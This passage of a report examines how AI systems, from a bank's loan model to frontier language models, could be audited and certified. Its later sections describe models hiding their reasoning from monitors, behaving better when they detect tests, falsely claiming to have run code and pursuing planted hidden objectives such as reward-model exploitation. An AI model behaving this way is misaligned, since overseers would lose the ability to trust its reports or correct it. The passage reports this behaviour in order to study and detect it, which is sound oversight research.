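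They distinguish access to the model from access to information around it:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it permits for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test applications, and "what if" questions about a refusal |
| White-box | Code, parameters and internal activity, with freedom to alter the model | Finding the cap directly; scrambling a network's weights to see whether its explanations change |
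| Outside-the-box | Training data, documentation, internal test results and details of deployment | Tracing logged decisions and checking whether the bank already knew of a fault |

How much this matters depends on the model. If incomes run from 0 to 12 and histories from 0 to 40, in whole units, there are only 533 possible applications, and the auditor could try them all. With 20 inputs of ten values each, there would be 10²⁰, too many to try. Casper and colleagues focus mainly on large, general-purpose models, for which their argument is much stronger than for a two-line formula.

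Even 533 perfect answers wouldn't prove that the bank uses the tested system for its customers. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the test and reduced emissions while it was running. To rule out something similar, the auditor needs the logs and the deployed code, whatever the size of the model.

Companies object that wider access puts trade secrets at risk, and that a stolen copy of a powerful model could do serious harm. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors don't need to take a copy away. A company could let them run white-box tests remotely through an interface that never releases the parameters, or have them work on its premises under a contract with penalties for leaks. Financial auditors already handle confidential records this way.

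That is a good answer for a bank, whose formula has commercial value but poses little danger to the public. It is less complete for the most capable models, because thieves can target every additional person with access, and an interface has to support tests its designers may not have foreseen. ISO/IEC 42006 sensibly requires the certifier to decide whether it can still audit properly when a client withholds confidential material. If it can't, the audit doesn't go ahead.

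### What happened when New York required audits

New York City has the best-studied law requiring audits of algorithms. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion there have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio. It also doesn't require the auditor to look at explanations, so the law's results are evidence about compulsory audits in general, not about tests of interpretability.

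For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, since many may not use such a tool, and employers have wide discretion to decide that theirs falls outside the law's definition. An outsider can't tell whether an employer that published neither document is breaking the law.

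*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 people working with the law. It concludes that the law had not created an effective system of audits, partly because it left key terms vague, including what counts as an independent auditor. Auditors also struggled to get the data they needed. Sixteen interviews can't establish how common these problems are, but they help explain why so few reports appeared.

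In December 2025, the Office of the New York State Comptroller published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, which reported that the city department in charge of enforcement had received only two complaints about these tools. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. When the auditors phoned the city's helpline to test the complaints process, three-quarters of their calls didn't reach the right department.

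These studies measure whether audits took place and whether the city enforced the law, but not whether the audits made hiring fairer, which would be hard to find out with so few reports. They suggest that a law on loan models shouldn't let lenders decide privately whether it applies to them, or rely on complaints from applicants who may not know a model was involved. A public register of lenders' models, including those a lender considers exempt, would deal with the first problem.

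### Who pays the auditor, and who checks the auditor

In most of these schemes, the company being assessed pays for the assessment. An auditor who fails too many clients may lose business to a more lenient one. ISO/IEC 42006 reduces this conflict of interest by forbidding certifiers to sell their ISO/IEC 42001 clients consulting on AI, information security, data protection or risk management, or to carry out their internal audits. Certifiers must also show that financial pressure doesn't compromise their decisions. But the company still chooses and pays its certifier.

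How auditors are chosen, paid and checked seems to affect how truthfully they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that had to undergo pollution audits. Normally each plant hired and paid its own auditor. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants reduced their emissions.

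The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the payment, the random assignment or the repeat measurements mattered most. Pollution is also easier to measure than understanding. Still, a lending scheme could copy the whole arrangement by charging every bank a levy, assigning auditors at random and repeating a few audits each year.

Accreditation is the usual check on certifiers. By March 2026 BSI (2026), a British certifier, had accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from bodies in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. On India's checklist, which covers one stage of the process, the certifier notes where its own documents address each clause, and the accreditation board's assessors mark "yes" or "no". This resembles the document checks that certifiers carry out on their clients, so observing real audits is also necessary. ISO/IEC's rules do require certifiers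 to watch their own auditors at work.

The United States may choose a lighter approach for advanced AI. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

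One reasonable objection to licensing evaluators now is that few people can evaluate advanced models well, and a slow or badly designed system could exclude some of them while protecting established firms from competition. But without any vetting, a developer could hire whoever was easiest to satisfy. A middle course would be to leave the profession open, require evaluators to disclose their fees and their other work for the developer, and let a public body repeat evaluations and bar evaluators whose results prove unreliable.

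## Frontier models, system cards and evidence from inside the model

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are harder to document than a model built for one task. Suppose the bank replaces its score with a large language model that reads each application, recommends a decision and writes a reason. The model's developer also sells it to programmers, hospitals and schools.

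A model card for the loan formula could state one intended use and give an error rate for young applicants. The developer of a language model doesn't know most of its uses in advance, and a low error rate on medical questions is no evidence about its accuracy on loans. Reading the model's billions of parameters doesn't help either, so a reader is left with what the model writes. Many frontier models write a passage of reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. This passage may not describe the computation that produced the answer, even though it looks like the explanation a loan officer needs.

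### Whether written reasoning is faithful

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

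An assessor could run a similar test at the bank by submitting the same application with two different postcodes. If the recommendation changes but the reasoning mentions only income, the reasoning is unfaithful. The test needs only black-box access, but it can't catch influences the assessor doesn't think to vary.

Developers also monitor models' chains of thought for misconduct, but this is becoming less reliable. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes OpenAI's finding of a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. In one test, telling the model that a monitor was present could make its reasoning much shorter. Forkast reports that Astra's design leaves less legible traces than its predecessor's. It also reports that "controllability", a measure of how well a model can shape its reasoning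 as instructed, rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. Reasoning that a model can shape on instruction is weaker evidence of what the model is doing, although Forkast calls the increase an improvement.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* replies that these findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI has seen no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. This is somewhat reassuring about Astra's conduct, but a certificate based on reading one model's reasoning would still give a buyer little information about the next model.

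Buyers should also check how a developer defines its terms. In its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic defines "unfaithful thinking" as reasoning that would surprise someone who had seen only the model's answer. It reports slightly more of this in Mythos 5.1 than in one recent model and less than in two others. A model could do well on this measure even if neither its reasoning nor its answer reflected the underlying computation.

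### What developers must document

The AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them since August 2025. The European Commission hasn't requested a harmonised standard for these models, so developers can instead follow a voluntary code, the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form that covers the information the Act requires. According to the Commission, any developer of a general-purpose model can use this chapter to demonstrate compliance, while the safety and security chapter concerns only the few with the most advanced models.

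Different readers are entitled to different parts of the *Model Documentation Form*. Developers should give companies that build on the model their part without waiting for a request. The Commission's AI Office must request its part, stating a legal basis and a purpose, and national authorities must go through the AI Office. The form has no category for the public. One of the first fields in Dastra's fillable copy of the form is for evidence of the model's authenticity.

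California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, relies more on publication. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB 53* says that covered developers must publish a risk management framework and post a report before they release a new frontier model. They send other material to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the reports summarise the model's capabilities, intended uses, risk assessments and any third-party evaluations.

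| Document | Who can read it | What comes closest to interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| EU form, part for companies that build on the model | Those companies | The model's architecture, capabilities and limits |
| EU form, part for authorities | The AI Office and, through it, national authorities | Design choices and the reasons for them, and what training optimises |
| California report | Anyone | Capabilities, intended uses and the results of risk assessments |
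| California summaries of risks from internal use | The Office of Emergency Services | Nothing specific |

None of these documents has to show that anyone can understand how the model produces an output. The details for authorities include "the relevance of the different parameters", but only "as applicable", a qualification that the technical file for a high-risk system doesn't have. A bank that builds a loan system on the model should receive enough information to understand well what the model can and can't do. It won't necessarily learn why the model recommended refusing a particular loan, though it may owe the applicant an explanation.

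The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) is aimed at catastrophic risk, so it isn't meant to cover harms such as a biased loan recommendation. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it doesn't require anyone to check the reports before publication. Lawmakers dropped the compulsory third-party audits included in earlier proposals, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

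### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about how they build their models, what the models are like, and how the models are used. The researchers designed the indicators, had outsiders review them, and invited 23 companies to submit reports. Seven did, and the researchers wrote reports on six more. Companies could respond to their initial scores before the researchers set the final ones.

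The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while the other 12 companies averaged about 36. The 2024 average was 58, but the researchers have since redesigned the indicators, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that companies became more secretive.

IBM's score measures disclosure, so a loan officer may understand an IBM model's recommendation no better than one from the model of a company that scored 20. The scores also partly reflect companies' willingness to participate, since a company that writes its own report can disclose information that outsiders would never find.

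### What a 2025 system card reported

Developers publish much of their evidence in system cards, the long reports that accompany new frontier models. California lets developers include their compulsory reports in these cards. Some cards now include evidence from inside the model, mostly about whether it behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, describes an experiment in which researchers found patterns of internal activity associated with recognising that a situation was fake or a test. When they suppressed those patterns and reran scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, it misbehaved more often in some cases. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests accounted for part of the model's good behaviour, but still judged it better aligned than its predecessors.

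*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a related experiment that used only written reasoning. A model's covert misconduct increased when researchers removed passages in which it noted that it might be in a test, and decreased when they inserted such passages. Interventions like these are stronger evidence than a correlation because they show what happens to the behaviour when the suspected cause changes.

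An outsider could repeat the second kind of experiment on any model whose reasoning can be edited, but repeating Anthropic's requires white-box access to Sonnet 4.5, which customers don't have.

### What the late-2026 cards reported

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents an Anthropic tool that turns a language model's internal activity into sentences. One copy of a language model receives a list of numbers recording the target model's internal activity at one point in a text and describes that activity in words. A second copy reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so a description that leaves out important information should score badly.

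A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, because the two copies could learn to use words in misleading ways. Fraser-Taliente's group acknowledge that the training does not directly reward faithful or readable descriptions. They found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their case studies with other methods.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, applies this tool to conversations Anthropic's monitoring had flagged as concerning. An AI investigator looked for places where the descriptions differed from what the model had written. Another AI sorted the findings into ten patterns, and people reviewed them. In one pattern, the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, although the descriptions suggested the outcome was settled before the reasoning began.

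In another case, the model wrote two versions of a computer opponent for a browser game and reported that the second won "in my runs", but it had no way to run code in that session. Anyone who read the conversation could tell that the claim was false. The descriptions included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session", which added evidence about whether the claim was an honest mistake.

Anthropic concluded that none of the ten patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern, but the evidence is too limited to clear the model. All the internal activity came from an early snapshot, not the released version. Monitoring had already flagged most of the conversations, so they can't show how common each pattern is. Anthropic also gives no error rate for the descriptions in this analysis.

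In its June system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that its interpretability analyses indicated the model was "aware" that some reckless or destructive actions were transgressive while it carried them out. This finding helps developers diagnose a problem, but a bank can't use it to estimate how often the problem will occur.

The card for Mythos 5.2, published in November, does include frequencies. An AI judge scored each test conversation from 1 to 10 on how strongly the internal evidence linked the model's recognition of a test to a choice it made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of conversations scored 6 or higher, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. But the card offers little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result, whereas the experiment on Sonnet 4.5 had at least measured such a change. The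 omission is serious because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is.

### What outsiders could check

Anthropic ran most of the tests in the Mythos 5.1 card internally. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, also tested the model. It had ten business days of access to the model and its visible reasoning, along with scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member (METR, 2026). Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

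METR was studying whether the model could speed up AI research, so its work can't confirm Anthropic's interpretations of the internal activity. In its summary for another model, Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) explicitly declines to assess whether the model has particular alignment properties. Deeper access is possible, however, as METR (2026) reports in its evaluation of Mythos 5.2 that it drew on much more internal information for a separate assessment of AI research at Anthropic.

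Outsiders can check the method better than the results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and working tools for popular open models, so a university could measure how often the descriptions are wrong on those models, but it couldn't rerun the browser game analysis on Mythos.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the card's transparency and verifiability with those of earlier cards and of cards from OpenAI and Google. It does not evaluate the models directly.

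System cards can also change after publication. OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after its release, adding, among other changes, that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Anyone citing a system card as evidence should therefore record the date of the version.

### Searching for a planted objective

One way to test audits is to plant a fault and see whether auditors find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a language model documents describing 52 supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. It also began to exploit others without being trained to. Its hidden objective was to do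 whatever it had learned that reward models would score highly.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the objective, using methods that included analysing internal activity, prompting the model to reveal its behaviour and searching the training data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

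The result supports giving auditors more than black-box access, but it doesn't show how much interpretability alone helped. The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and that data contained documents describing the flaws the model exploited. A real developer's training data might not contain such documents. Four teams and one model are also too few to estimate an error rate.

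Later experiments used AI agents as auditors, which makes it practical to repeat an audit many times. When Anthropic gave agents the same task in July 2025, a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised the success rate to 42%.

AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues published in 2026, contains 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as a secret political loyalty. Asking a model directly does not reveal its planted behaviour. Interpretability tools sometimes helped an auditing agent, but it did best with black-box tools that generated varied prompts. Some tools that worked well alone gave the agent little help, and it often failed to use them well.

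The descriptions of internal activity performed better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with the new tool beat those without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish, and could succeed even without the training data. This removes one of the main doubts about the 2025 experiment. But the tool's developers ran the test, and they used only one misaligned model, so the result can't establish that the tool would find other kinds of fault.

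### Proving a minimum accuracy

Unlike an audit, which samples a model's behaviour, a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) shows how understanding a very small network, whose task is to output the largest number in a list, can make such a proof shorter.

If each list has four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. A computer can try them all and calculate the exact accuracy. With ten numbers per list there are more than 10¹⁸, which is too many. But suppose researchers discover that the network works by giving the most weight to the largest number and copying it to the output. They can then build a proof in roughly these steps:

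1. Compare numbers two at a time and calculate from the network's parameters how much more weight the larger one receives. There are only 4,096 ordered pairs.
2. Check how strongly the network favours a number in its output after giving that number weight.
3. Calculate the most that the other numbers in a list could distort the result.
4. Count only the lists for which the correct answer would win even with that distortion.

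The share of lists that pass is a guaranteed minimum. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method in terms of a program called a verifier, V, which takes the network's parameters θ and an explanation E:

V(θ, E) ≤ the network's true accuracy

If the explanation is wrong, the guaranteed accuracy may fall to an uninformative 5%, but a valid proof can't overstate the model's accuracy. This would be very useful in certification because an assessor could check the proof without trusting the company that supplied the explanation. A faithful explanation tends to produce a higher guaranteed minimum or a shorter proof, so the proof also tests how faithful the explanation is.

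No explanation accounts for every parameter, so the proof has to assume that whatever remains unexplained does as much damage as possible. These worst-case assumptions accumulate from one part of the network to the next, which Gross and colleagues identify as a key obstacle. Their network had one layer and lacked components that ordinary language models contain. A 2024 follow-up by Wu and others studied small networks that perform operations from abstract algebra, which are still very far from a model with billions of parameters.

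Proving something about a larger model also requires an exact definition of the property, which better mathematics won't supply by itself. "Output the largest number" has an exact meaning, but nobody has defined "has no hidden objective" as exactly. A bank might sooner get a proof of a narrower property of a small network, for example that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score.

### Whether internal evidence should decide a release

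Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for interpretability as a safety test in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He hopes for a kind of brain scan for models that would be highly likely to reveal problems such as a tendency to deceive, and he expects such scans to become key to how companies test and deploy their most capable models. His goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He also mentions mortgage lending, where a legal duty to explain decisions can prevent lenders from using opaque models.

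Amodei's argument depends on the scan being independent of training. Training rewards a model for appearing well behaved, so a model might learn to pass behavioural tests without changing its aims. If developers never train against the scan, the model has less chance to learn how to defeat it. Amodei favoured requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability, but he did not ask governments to make the scan compulsory. He thought the field was too immature for a law to specify what companies should do.

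Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that current tools miss some of a model's internal activity and misdescribe other parts. Researchers who find no sign of deception therefore can't tell whether there was none or their tools missed it. More capable models might also think in ways the tools can't capture. Nanda considers behavioural testing alone unreliable too, and recommends using interpretability as one safeguard among several.

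Amodei and Nanda disagree more about how reliable interpretability tools can become than about how to use them, since Amodei also wants other safeguards. Current evidence better supports Nanda's caution. AuditBench shows that tools can fail to help an auditor, and the 2026 system cards don't report how often their readings of a model's internals are wrong.

Internal evidence should still have some influence on a release. A finding that a model knowingly fabricates test results is a good reason to delay the release and investigate, even if the tool misses many other faults. A scan that finds no faults is a much weaker reason to approve the release. A rule could therefore let internal evidence block a release but not replace other tests. Companies would then have a reason not to look very hard for faults, so the rule would have to specify how they search and let someone independent repeat the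 search.

### What a certifiable test would need

A certifier could start with a narrow claim, such as "this model does not secretly favour applicants who work for a particular employer". It could then collect 40 language models, plant such a bias in 20 of them, and have auditors examine all 40 without knowing which were which. Without the clean models, an auditor could find every planted bias by flagging every model.

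Suppose the auditors catch 17 of the 20 faulty models and wrongly flag two of the clean ones. The detection rate is 85%, but with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 97%. A larger set would narrow the interval only if the faults were varied enough, because twenty copies of one model with the same fault, planted in the same way, would mostly repeat a single result.

The agent's success in AuditBench also varied greatly with the training method used to plant the faults. A certifier should therefore report detection rates separately for each method, and keep some of the faulty models secret so that companies can't tune their tools to them. Even then, accidental faults may be harder to find than planted ones, and the test's error rate would not measure how much harder.

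The auditors would need white-box access to the version that customers will use, because tests on an early snapshot like the one in the Mythos 5.1 card could miss a fault introduced by later training. The certifier would also have to set the pass mark before seeing the results. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that it isn't clear how high a result on the Mythos 5.2 card's biological-risk tests would have triggered stricter treatment.

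The test scenarios need checking too, because models can recognise them. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Meta's Muse Spark named two evaluation organisations in its reasoning and called their scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", traps set to tempt a model into misconduct. An auditor could suppress the internal signs of recognition and rerun the scenarios, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. The loan model would fail if it began to favour the employer's staff only after those signs were suppressed.
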